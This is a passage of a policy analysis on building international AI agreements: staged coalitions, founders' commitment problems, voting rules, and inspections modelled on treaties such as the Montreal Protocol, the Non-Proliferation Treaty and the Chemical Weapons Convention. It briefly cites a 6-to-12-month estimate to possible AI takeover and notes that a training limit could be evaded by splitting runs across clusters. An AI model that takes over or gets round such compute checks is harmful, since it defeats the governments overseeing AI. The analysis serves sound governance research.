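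Forethought expects a small group to reach agreement faster, spend less effort on each decision and face fewer legal restrictions on sharing sensitive technology. Intelsat was agreed quickly, which supports the first point, but the small size of the group may not have been the main reason. Forethought notes that Europe's weak position in the 1960s helped keep the talks short. The Netherlands now has far more leverage through ASML, so a modern negotiation with only nine members could still be slow if some hold out for a better deal.

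The draft also protects the smaller founders from the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be outside American territory, and every founder's leaders would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model's weights and split them between the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them. In the footnotes to his proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept the switches. A milder version would give each founder ownership of a fixed fraction of the chips.

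### MIRI's stages and inducements

A halt can also begin with a few states. Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they offer as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. The two governments set up secure communications, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries start to disclose information voluntarily, in the same format.
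3. The United States and China negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways of checking compliance. Other countries make safety commitments and invest in shared research.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They apply the solutions and build it safely.

The two leading powers negotiate the limits, while other countries contribute information and promises early on. Those countries could see the monitoring working before they had to accept it, and each stage would require less of governments than signing the whole treaty at once.

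To attract members, MIRI would let them use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and would give poorer countries technical help and help cover their costs. Monitoring is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to watch them, so the founders would do most of the early work. Under the draft treaty, members of the two-country council would also fund the regular budget. A small country that joined later would therefore enter a cheaper system.

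The disadvantages of staying out would grow. Besides refusing to sell chips to outsiders, members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services and restrict outsiders' access to raw materials for AI hardware. MIRI expects an outsider's existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. An outsider could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop allowing this too.

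These inducements could bring in a government that mainly wants AI services. They offer less to one that wants a say in decisions, because the draft sets no date or condition that would entitle a new member to a council seat. Even after joining, a government would need every council member's approval to buy chip-making equipment. The computing access could also spread dangerous capabilities, though supervision would reduce that risk.

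### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful agreement that started small and grew. Twenty-four countries, most of them rich, signed it that September along with the European Economic Community. It could take effect once at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, a condition met by January 1989. The first targets were modest, requiring parties to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and halve it by the late 1990s.

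The Montreal Protocol's founders used trade restrictions to discourage other states from staying out. Parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. The protocol also provided for restrictions on products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt from these measures if it obeyed the same limits and reported its data. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person could join and delay the cuts for ten years.

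China and India still refused to join. Both expected their people to buy many more refrigerators, and they wanted help paying for substitutes for CFCs. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and they created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

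The London amendments also gave developing countries more power. Under the original rules, tightening the limits required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, and those parties had to account for at least half of total consumption, which favoured the rich countries. The new rule required separate majorities among developing and developed countries. The two groups also received equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the fund. If the promised money did not arrive, a developing country could report that it was unable to comply, and the parties could not begin proceedings against it until they had met to consider the problem.

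The effects of money and trade pressure are hard to separate because both were in place when most countries joined. China and India rejected an offer that included trade restrictions and a grace period, then changed their minds after the parties added the fund. That suggests the money was decisive for them. The trade measures probably mattered more to exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992.

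The protocol faced easier conditions than an AI agreement would. CFCs could not give any country lasting dominance over the others, and some of the founders' companies hoped to sell the substitutes. The founders therefore lost little by sharing control, and they gained protection for the ozone layer when others joined. Air sampling can also reveal secret CFC production, but not a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that somebody was again producing a banned CFC, and later work traced much of it to eastern China.

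The ten-year grace period would not transfer easily to an AI treaty either. The ozone layer could survive a few more years of emissions from poor countries, but a halt could fail if one new member had permission to train a dangerous model. An AI treaty could safely give newcomers extra time to pay their dues or set up a regulator, but not to obey the main limit.

### Why founders might not keep their promise

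The American government gave up control of Intelsat when it expected its lead to shrink. The founders of an AGI project might expect their lead to grow, since AI that speeds up research could increase it each month. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make a deal like Intelsat again if its dominance is growing.

In an extreme case, the founders could ignore the promise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI leads very quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become a de facto world government. It might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone from building a rival system. It would then share power only if it chose to. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If AGI arrives before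 the renegotiation, the founders could by then be strong enough to refuse it.

A coalition might be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country. If the United States built AGI alone, other governments could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought points out that these threats would be less likely to work against a coalition that had more military power and contained the whole chip supply chain. Bringing the Netherlands and Japan into the founding group gives those two countries more influence but removes a source of leverage for everyone left outside.

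Governments considering whether to join can foresee all this. Let *b* be the benefit that a country receives on joining, *s* the value of the share of power it has been promised later, and *q* the chance that the founders keep the promise. If *o* is what the country could get by staying out, it gains from joining when:

***b* + *q* × *s* > *o***

Suppose the later share of power is worth 10 and staying out is worth 5, in invented units. If joining brings an immediate benefit of 2, the country will join only if it believes the founders are more than 30% likely to keep their word. If the benefit is 4, anything above 10% is enough. Trade restrictions on outsiders also help by making it less valuable to stay out, but a country that joins only for that reason has little loyalty to the agreement and may leave if the pressure weakens.

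The commitment problem should be milder in a halt. If the limits work, the United States and China will not gain much power through AI while other states wait for a seat. Their ability to control everyone else's chips may also decline as more countries learn to make chips. They would then be in a position more like America's in 1964, with a reason to offer other states votes later in exchange for early cooperation. MIRI's draft makes no such offer.

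### Making the promise believable

An automatic right to join would stop founders from closing the group to newcomers. Any state can join the Montreal Protocol without existing members' permission. Intelsat was open to every member of the telecommunication union, but its committee could set the financial conditions for states that joined after the agreement had closed for signature. Forethought's draft treats excluding a willing member as a major decision, so a country that meets the conditions is admitted unless two-thirds of the votes go against it. This protects entry well but not the value of membership, because the founders can still outvote everyone who joins later.

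Setting a fixed date for transferring votes would address that weakness. Intelsat's timetable had dates for a report and a conference, but nothing happened automatically if the talks dragged on, and newcomers needed American consent to reduce American power. A stronger treaty could say, for example, that the American share falls from 52% to 40% on a fixed date unless the other members agree to postpone the change. The founders would then need other members' votes to keep their power. A dominant founder could still break the treaty, but it would have to do so openly and might lose the cooperation of its allies and its own engineers.

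Control over hardware could support the legal promise. The switches and divided weights that Forethought proposes would restrain the United States, but only the founders would hold them. Giving one switch and one part of the weights to representatives of later members would let them stop the project if the transfer did not happen. It would also create another way for the weights to be stolen and another chance of a mistaken shutdown. Continued US dependence on imported chips would be a less intrusive safeguard, but Forethought notes that this dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI.

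Benefits that start at once require less trust than votes promised for later. The Montreal fund let both sides take small risks in turn, as donors paid for particular projects over several years and recipients cut their use of CFCs as the money came. Founders can quickly cut off access to a supervised computing cluster, but they cannot easily take back money that a country has already spent on hospitals. Large advance payments would reassure the newcomer more but would be riskier for the founders, because the newcomer could take the money and leave.

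Another way to avoid the problem is to choose founders that have no AI lead to protect. In a LessWrong post, eva b summarises a proposal for middle powers to start the coalition without the United States or China. They would control exports of AI-related hardware and software, refuse AI services from non-members, and respond to dangerous development with penalties that could rise to full economic isolation. But these founders would find it much harder to make a superpower stop dangerous development, especially one that supplies their weapons or buys a large part of their exports.

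### Whether there is time for a second stage

Past agreements took years to widen.

| Agreement or proposal | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Interim terms to permanent terms | 8½ years |
| Montreal Protocol | Signing to agreement on a fund | 2 years 9 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Signing to China's entry | 3 years 9 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Signing to India's entry | 4 years 9 months |
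| Forethought's draft | AGI to permanent terms | Up to 5 years |

Christiano's 6 to 12 months to a possible AI takeover is shorter than any of the historical intervals. At the threefold rate, MIRI's limit would shrink from sixteen chips to one in two and a half years. A coalition moving at the Montreal Protocol's pace would take longer than that to admit China.

If a halt succeeded, the founders' limits and research bans would slow the advance of AI and leave more time to admit other states. The first stage would still need to cover everyone able to build a dangerous system soon, but countries further behind could join over several years. This gives the staged approach its best chance, provided that the research bans keep those countries behind.

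A project to build AGI has a harder problem, because its first stage uses up the time needed for its second. Forethought wants the coalition to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control over its development would justify it. He has since become more doubtful about an international project, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI research will accelerate more slowly. Slower progress would leave more time to renegotiate and make the founding states less dominant, but it would also weaken the case for creating such a powerful project.

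The coalition could move the second stage to before AGI. For example, the treaty could forbid training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP until the new voting rules took effect. The founders would then have a strong reason to finish the talks, and newcomers would bargain while they still had something to withhold. But a newcomer could use the same rule to delay the next run until it got better terms, and a rival outside the coalition could keep training in the meantime.

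## Whether more members make an agreement slower, weaker or less secure

A new member can delay a coalition's next training run only if the treaty lets it block decisions. Some treaties give every member that power and others give it to none, so the number of members is a poor guide to how quickly a coalition can act without the voting rule.

### Members and vetoes

Suppose that each government has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed change, and that governments decide independently. If all *n* of them must agree, the chance that the change passes is:

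**0.95ⁿ**

With two governments the chance is 90%, and with 20 it is 36%. With 190, nearly every member of the United Nations, it is about 1 in 17,000.

An AI agreement would need many changes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a recommendation to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, or about six times a year. The table shows the chance of passing one change and of passing six in a row.

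| Governments voting | One change, all must agree | Six changes in a row, all must agree | One change, simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 190 | 0.006% | Practically zero | Over 99.9% |

Even the two-member council in MIRI's draft would have about a 50% chance of blocking at least one revision in a year, while twenty governments voting by majority would almost never block one.

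Real governments don't decide independently. If 190 of them followed the lead of five blocs, they would agree unanimously 77% of the time. Negotiators can also amend a rejected proposal and try again. But a government with a veto may hold out for a concession on something else, so the 95% is probably too high if every government has one.

The speed of decisions depends on how many governments vote, and a treaty can bind many more than that. A hundred countries could join MIRI's agreement without making its council any slower. Evidence from environmental treaties gives some reason to doubt that countries would refuse to join without a veto. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared 211 treaties and found that those requiring unanimous decisions attracted no more members than the rest. The result surprised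 the researchers, since a veto protects a country from rules it dislikes. The finding supports a large conference with majority voting better than MIRI's council, because a country that gives up its veto usually keeps its vote, and most members of MIRI's agreement would have neither.

### How long arms agreements took

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and would not give up its veto. That December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN commission considering the Baruch Plan voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it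 in the Security Council. Limiting the talks to the United States and the Soviet Union would not have settled their disagreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took just under three years to negotiate. The United States presented a draft to an eighteen-nation committee in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own a month later. They disagreed mainly about whether America's allies, especially West Germany, could share control of nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank. Other countries then won additions on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Negotiating with the wider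 group therefore added less than a year to the two years the superpowers had taken. Those two years were not purely a superpower negotiation, however, because allies influenced the American position throughout. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), West Germany played a key role in negotiating the inspection rules.

The slow negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention may have had more to do with inspections than with the number of governments involved. About 40 governments, all of which had to agree, worked on it from 1980 to 1992. Many of the same governments had completed the Biological Weapons Convention in under three years, but that treaty had no inspections, whereas the chemical one required inspections of ordinary chemical plants. The Soviet Union resisted such visits until 1987, and Vaynman and Volpe note that companies pressed for limits on inspection to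 protect their trade secrets.

Talks between two countries have also been slow. American and Soviet negotiators discussed intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983 and again from 1985 to 1987. Coe and Vaynman report that the negotiators were still arguing about inspections in the last stages, after they had settled which missiles to ban. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

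| Negotiation | Governments taking part | Checks on compliance | Time to an agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 12 | International control of nuclear work | Never agreed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 18, one of them absent | Inspection of civilian nuclear plants | 2 years 10 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About 25 | None | 2 years 9 months |
| First strategic arms agreement (SALT I) | 2 | Satellites | 2 years 6 months |
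| Intermediate-range missiles | 2 | Inspectors on site | About 7 years, with a break |
| Anti-satellite weapons | 2 | Never settled | Never agreed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 40 | Inspectors on site, including in industry | About 12 years |

The need for on-site inspections seems to have affected how long the treaties took more than the number of governments did. The two treaties that took longest both had such inspections, and the three quickest either had none or limited them to civilian nuclear plants. However, seven cases are too few to separate the causes properly, and the end of the Cold War sped up the chemical treaty. An American-Chinese halt would need intrusive inspections, so even with only two governments, an agreement could well take longer than a few months.

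Requiring more ratifications clearly did delay treaties after signature. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not take effect until 65 countries had ratified it, which was part of the reason it took more than four years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications and took 20 months, while the missile treaty needed two and took less than six months. An AI treaty could avoid most of this delay by taking effect between its first few members and letting others ratify later.

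### Why more members might weaken the rules

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the best-known argument that broad agreements are shallow. In one of their examples, a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping and any enforcement, and pollution increased.

Downs and his co-authors later built a model of the problem and concluded that an organisation should start with committed members and admit others as they become more willing to cooperate. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) presents a simplified version with eleven states. Suppose the most ambitious state wants to emit 1 unit of pollution, the next 2, and so on up to 11. If all eleven vote on a common limit, they adopt the middle state's preference, which is 6. If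 the five most ambitious states form their own group, the limit is 3.

The tougher limit may still achieve less. Without an agreement, the eleven states emit 66 units. If a limit of 6 applies to all eleven, and states that want to emit less continue to do so, the total falls to 51. If a limit of 3 applies to only five states, the total is 63. In this example, the weaker agreement prevents five times as much pollution as the stricter one.

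For AI the total matters much less, because one dangerous project could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the numbers measure computing power and training becomes dangerous above 4 units. The broad agreement fails because it permits 6, and the narrow one because outsiders can still use up to 11. Only a limit of 4 or less that binds all eleven states would work, and a majority of them would vote against it. Whichever group wrote the rules, someone would have to persuade, pay or pressure the reluctant states.

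The trade-off disappears in Gilligan's own model, which drops the assumption by Downs and his co-authors that every member follows the same limit. Many real treaties set different limits for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gases. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites. Each limit must leave that state at least as well off as rejecting the offer and waiting for another would, and must give it no reason to cheat. If any invited state refuses, bargaining continues with a new proposer.

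He works through a case with five states. Left alone, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

| | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer emits | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other original members emits | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state emits | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Total | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Admitting the fifth and most reluctant state makes three of the other members cut their emissions more. They benefit when the fifth state reduces its pollution, so they will still sign if the proposer asks them for larger cuts in return. The proposer keeps a little of the gain by emitting slightly more.

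The fifth state would prefer to stay out and benefit from everyone else's cuts. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which he acknowledges is a limitation. A government invited to join an AI halt might also prefer to stay out if it expected the halt to go ahead without it, since it would be safer and still free to build AI.

Gilligan dropped the assumption that every member must accept the same terms, but an AI halt needs it for the ceiling on training runs, which has to be the same for everyone. The trade-off between adding members and keeping the agreement strong therefore applies to that rule. Other terms can vary, so a halt could hold every member to 10²⁴ FLOP while charging rich countries more, or offering more computing access to countries that give up more.

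In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier compare a single agreement with separate deals for each state. A single agreement is wasteful because it offers every state the same inducement, including states that would have complied for less. Separate deals can fit each state, but each one has to be negotiated. If 20 states each made a deal with every other, they would need 190 deals. If two founders instead made one joint offer to each of the other 18, they would need only 18 deals, plus the agreement between themselves. A common ceiling with separate payments could therefore limit dilution while keeping the delay manageable.

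The order of negotiation may matter too. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups struggle to agree on deep commitments in a first trade agreement because their members want different things. They expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. If the same were true of AI treaties, the founders would do best to agree on the ceiling before the wider talks began.

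### What environmental treaties show about participation

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 treaties, all open to any country. They recorded which features each treaty's text contained and counted its ratifications up to 2006, allowing for the treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open.

| Feature | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
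| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Technical or financial help for all members | 79% more |
| Technical or financial help for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Demanding rules therefore reduced membership, but by less than the usual argument implies. Countries avoided precise targets but did not seem to mind monitoring or enforcement. Help for developing countries had by far the largest association with membership. Treaties that offered it had about seven and a half times as many ratifications. Some of that difference must arise because negotiators are more likely to offer such help in treaties that they want poor countries to join. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but could not correct for it.

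Their model is also unreliable for individual treaties. It predicts 64 ratifications for the Kyoto Protocol, which had 109, and 56 for a convention on pollution from ships, which had 26.

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, reached a less encouraging result. They tracked whether and when 162 countries ratified 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a dispute procedure. In any given year, a country that had not yet ratified a treaty had almost 24% lower odds of doing so if the treaty was hard.

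Hard treaties are moderately less likely to be ratified than soft ones. If a country had a 10% chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty, it would have about a 7.8% chance of ratifying a hard one. After five years the chances would be 41% and 33%. A country's constitution mattered at least as much. The odds were about a third lower where ratification needed more than a simple majority in the legislature, as it does in the US Senate. Even an agreement between two countries would face that obstacle if one of them were the United States.

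The studies conflict less than they appear to. Spilker and Koubi had worked on the earlier study and reused its coding of treaties, so their paper partly re-examines the same evidence. They combined features that the earlier study had treated separately, and the features that count towards making a treaty hard include numerical targets, which deterred countries in the earlier study. The studies still disagree, because Spilker and Koubi found the same deterrent effect even when any one of the three features was enough to make a treaty hard, whereas the earlier study found that dispute procedures attracted members. Both found that assistance was associated with more ratifications.

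Neither study could observe treaties that governments never finished. If diplomats proposed ten treaties with strict monitoring and powerful countries killed seven, the three survivors would be those whose monitoring no country strongly objected to. A researcher who looked only at those three would conclude that monitoring doesn't deter countries. Negotiators may also weaken a treaty's monitoring until the countries they want will accept it. Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had monitoring, and they concede that much of it may be little more than nominal. Their main results held separately for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies, which suggests that no single type of country had shaped the treaties to suit itself. But they think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, and perhaps how much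 monitoring and enforcement do too.

The finding on monitoring is therefore weak support for an AI treaty whose inspectors could enter a data centre and read a developer's code. The finding on assistance is stronger, because both studies agree on it and it fits the history of the Montreal Protocol. But it applies mainly to countries that lack the money or expertise to comply. A rich country with its own AI developers would give up power and profit by complying, and no environmental fund has had to compensate anyone for losses of that kind.

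### Inspections that expose too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs monitoring that deters cheating without endangering the monitored state, and sometimes no level of access does both. Suppose deterrence needs a 70% chance of detection, but the monitored state can safely allow only enough access for 60%. Then no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. If satellites alone provided a 70% chance, a deal would be possible without inspectors.

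The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a side that cheated would gain no more than it would by arming openly without a treaty, and a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race. For AI, this means that a treaty need not make matters worse, but perfect information would not stop a developer that could build superintelligence faster than others could react.

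Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly the two conditions can conflict. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had ended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. By 1996 Iraq had suspended them, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. It most closely guarded Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and protected his life. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and their suspicion contributed to the 2003 invasion.

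Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily count them, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because France relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, and British ministers feared that inspections would show France how little they had to back it up.

France was a friendly country, so the British case suggests that a state may fear exposing its weakness to an ally as much as exposing its secrets to an enemy. Each additional inspecting government can therefore give the inspected state a new reason to object, and can also leak what it learns. If each government with full access had an independent 5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with two governments and 64% with twenty.

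These figures assume that every member sees everything. A treaty can instead provide for a single team of inspectors who tell the members only whether a site has complied. A new member then increases the number of people who see the secrets only if it adds an inspector. And in a halt between the United States and China, the most damaging leak would be from one founder to the other, which could happen without any other members.

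More members could reduce the need for intrusive inspections. If Taiwan and the Netherlands belonged to the agreement, they could supply records of who had bought advanced chips and the machines to make them. Inspectors who knew how many chips a country had received would have less need to search for them, although the records would not cover smuggled or domestically made chips.

### Trusted inspectors and limited disclosure

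Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could in principle avoid the conflict by seeing everything and reporting only on compliance. Both sides would have to trust it to report a violation and to keep everything else secret. The UN inspectors in Iraq failed to keep what they saw secret, because a member's intelligence service had infiltrated them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has had more success. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because these would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe think the technology made this choice easier. Nuclear plants are few, expensive and separate from most other military and industrial activity, so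 even a thorough inspection of a reactor would reveal little about the army.

Limited disclosure relies less on anyone's good faith. The 1987 missile treaty required inspectors at a Soviet factory that also made missiles the treaty allowed. The United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles. It would not catch every violation, but both governments decided it would catch enough.

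A similar device for AI might count the operations performed by a cluster of chips and report only whether the total had passed the legal limit, without revealing the model, the data or the training method. This would suit MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP much better than its rules for medium-sized runs, which require developers to hand over their code and data in advance. If an international agency installed the counters and published the results, an extra member would learn only what was already public.

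Such counters would have weaknesses that the missile sensor did not. A missile has to leave the factory through a gate, but a developer could evade the computing limit by splitting a training run between several clusters, unless the agency added their totals together. The owner of the chips would also have physical control of them, and a government would have years to look for a way to tamper with the counters. A counter also could not detect a breach of MIRI's research ban, because a scientist can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. Checks on chips could therefore protect secrets while enforcing the computing limit, but someone would still have to interview researchers or rely on informants to enforce the research ban.

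### Which treaties an AI agreement would resemble

Environmental treaties are a reasonable guide to what most countries would do about an AI halt. As with those treaties, the about 190 governments that do not lead AI development would weigh the cost of complying, the help on offer and the temptation to let others do the work. Spilker and Koubi expect their results to apply less where members can punish a violation in kind, as when a country answers a tariff with a tariff. Answering pollution with more pollution would not be sensible. AI falls between these cases, because answering a banned training run with another would increase the danger, but cutting off the violator's supply of chips would not.

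Arms control is the better comparison for the United States, China and the few other countries that could soon build dangerous AI systems, because they have secrets to protect and may gain a great deal from cheating. But arms treaties have handled those problems in very different ways, so the forecast depends on which weapon AI most resembles.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armies and industries use them. Conditions for an arms control agreement were best when the uses were easy to tell apart and the technology was not widespread. When the uses were hard to tell apart and the technology was widespread, as with drones, cyber weapons and motor vehicles, inspectors would have had to look closely at almost everything. The only arms control agreement in that "dead zone" was the Biological Weapons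 Convention, which had serious problems with verification. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. They also left microprocessors out of their data because a chip is only a component of a weapon.

A halt would ban large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell a civilian run from a military one. AI software would otherwise seem to belong in the dead zone, since the same model can serve a hospital or an army. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and measure how much training took place. Inspecting the largest data centres, which are few, expensive and visible from space, would resemble inspecting nuclear plants. Clusters of 16 chips could sit in any office or military base, so inspecting them would be much more like inspecting drones.

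A technology can also become harder to control by treaty as its uses change. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because satellites then had few uses and American intelligence could tell them apart. During the 1970s armies and companies came to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also destroy it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify. AI could follow the same course as training needs fewer chips and more of the economy depends on chips. Governments could slow the change by keeping large training clusters in buildings separate from military work and ordinary commercial computing, so that inspectors would see little unrelated information.

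## Whether sharing benefits spreads dangerous capability

If governments kept the largest training clusters apart from other computing, they could offer many of AI's benefits to countries that agreed not to build dangerous systems. Governments have tried a similar bargain with nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a policy of helping other countries use nuclear technology for research, medicine and electricity. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, runs a technical cooperation programme for such projects and also inspects nuclear plants. Later, under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounced nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able to share it promised to do so.

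The bargain was risky because civilian and military programmes need many of the same things. Physicists and engineers who learn to run a reactor have some of the skills needed to build a bomb. A running reactor produces plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium concentrated enough for a weapon. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

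Assistance seems to attract members to treaties. The nuclear record can help show whether assistance also gives some recipients the means to build what those treaties forbid.

### Evidence that nuclear assistance backfired

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help often considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

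Checking a recipient's intentions at the start would not show a nuclear supplier whether the recipient will later want a bomb, because new threats can change those intentions. A government may sincerely want only electricity when it signs an agreement, then face a hostile neighbour ten years later. By then it has trained engineers and working reactors, so a bomb would cost it less than if it started from nothing.

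In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They linked agency help with the nuclear fuel cycle (turning uranium into fuel and handling it after use) to a greater likelihood of weapons activity. This is awkward for the agency, which also inspects plants to prevent such activity.

Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) makes a narrower argument than Fuhrmann's. According to Hymans's *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2011), Kroenig objects only to "sensitive" assistance, such as the export of reprocessing technology. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can share most nuclear technology and withhold a few dangerous parts, whereas Fuhrmann's argument implies that there may be no part they can safely share.

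### Evidence that power reactors did not spread the bomb

Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. Twenty-eight countries with such programmes never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 countries that did pursue them after the first power reactor opened in 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

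| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors already operating | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
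| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row gives Fuhrmann only weak support, because it reflects about four new weapons programmes among countries with energy programmes and eleven among the rest. One of the four was Iran's, which began while construction of its power reactor was suspended. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which itself makes a weapons programme easier. After Miller controlled for income and industry, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

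Miller ran the analysis nine times, varying the controls and the definition of a nuclear energy programme. Energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking nuclear weapons in seven versions, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. With so few cases, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. The results are evidence against the view that power reactors greatly increase the danger, but they don't rule out a smaller increase.

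### Why reactors may restrain as well as help

Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. A country that builds power reactors builds them in public, buys from foreign companies and usually has to admit inspectors, so intelligence agencies have known sites, people and purchases to watch. A government that wants to avoid attention may do better to build a small enrichment plant in secret. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could develop nuclear weapons by the 1990s only if it soon obtained a large foreign reactor. Iraq secretly pursued enrichment instead, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

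American assessments of countries with energy programmes were correct about 37% of the time, barely more than the 33% for countries without them. Analysts seem to have become more suspicious without becoming much more accurate. The added suspicion helps prevent a country from secretly getting the bomb, but also raises the risk of punishing one that is further from a weapon than analysts believe. Miller had to rely on assessments the government had chosen to declassify, which may not be typical.

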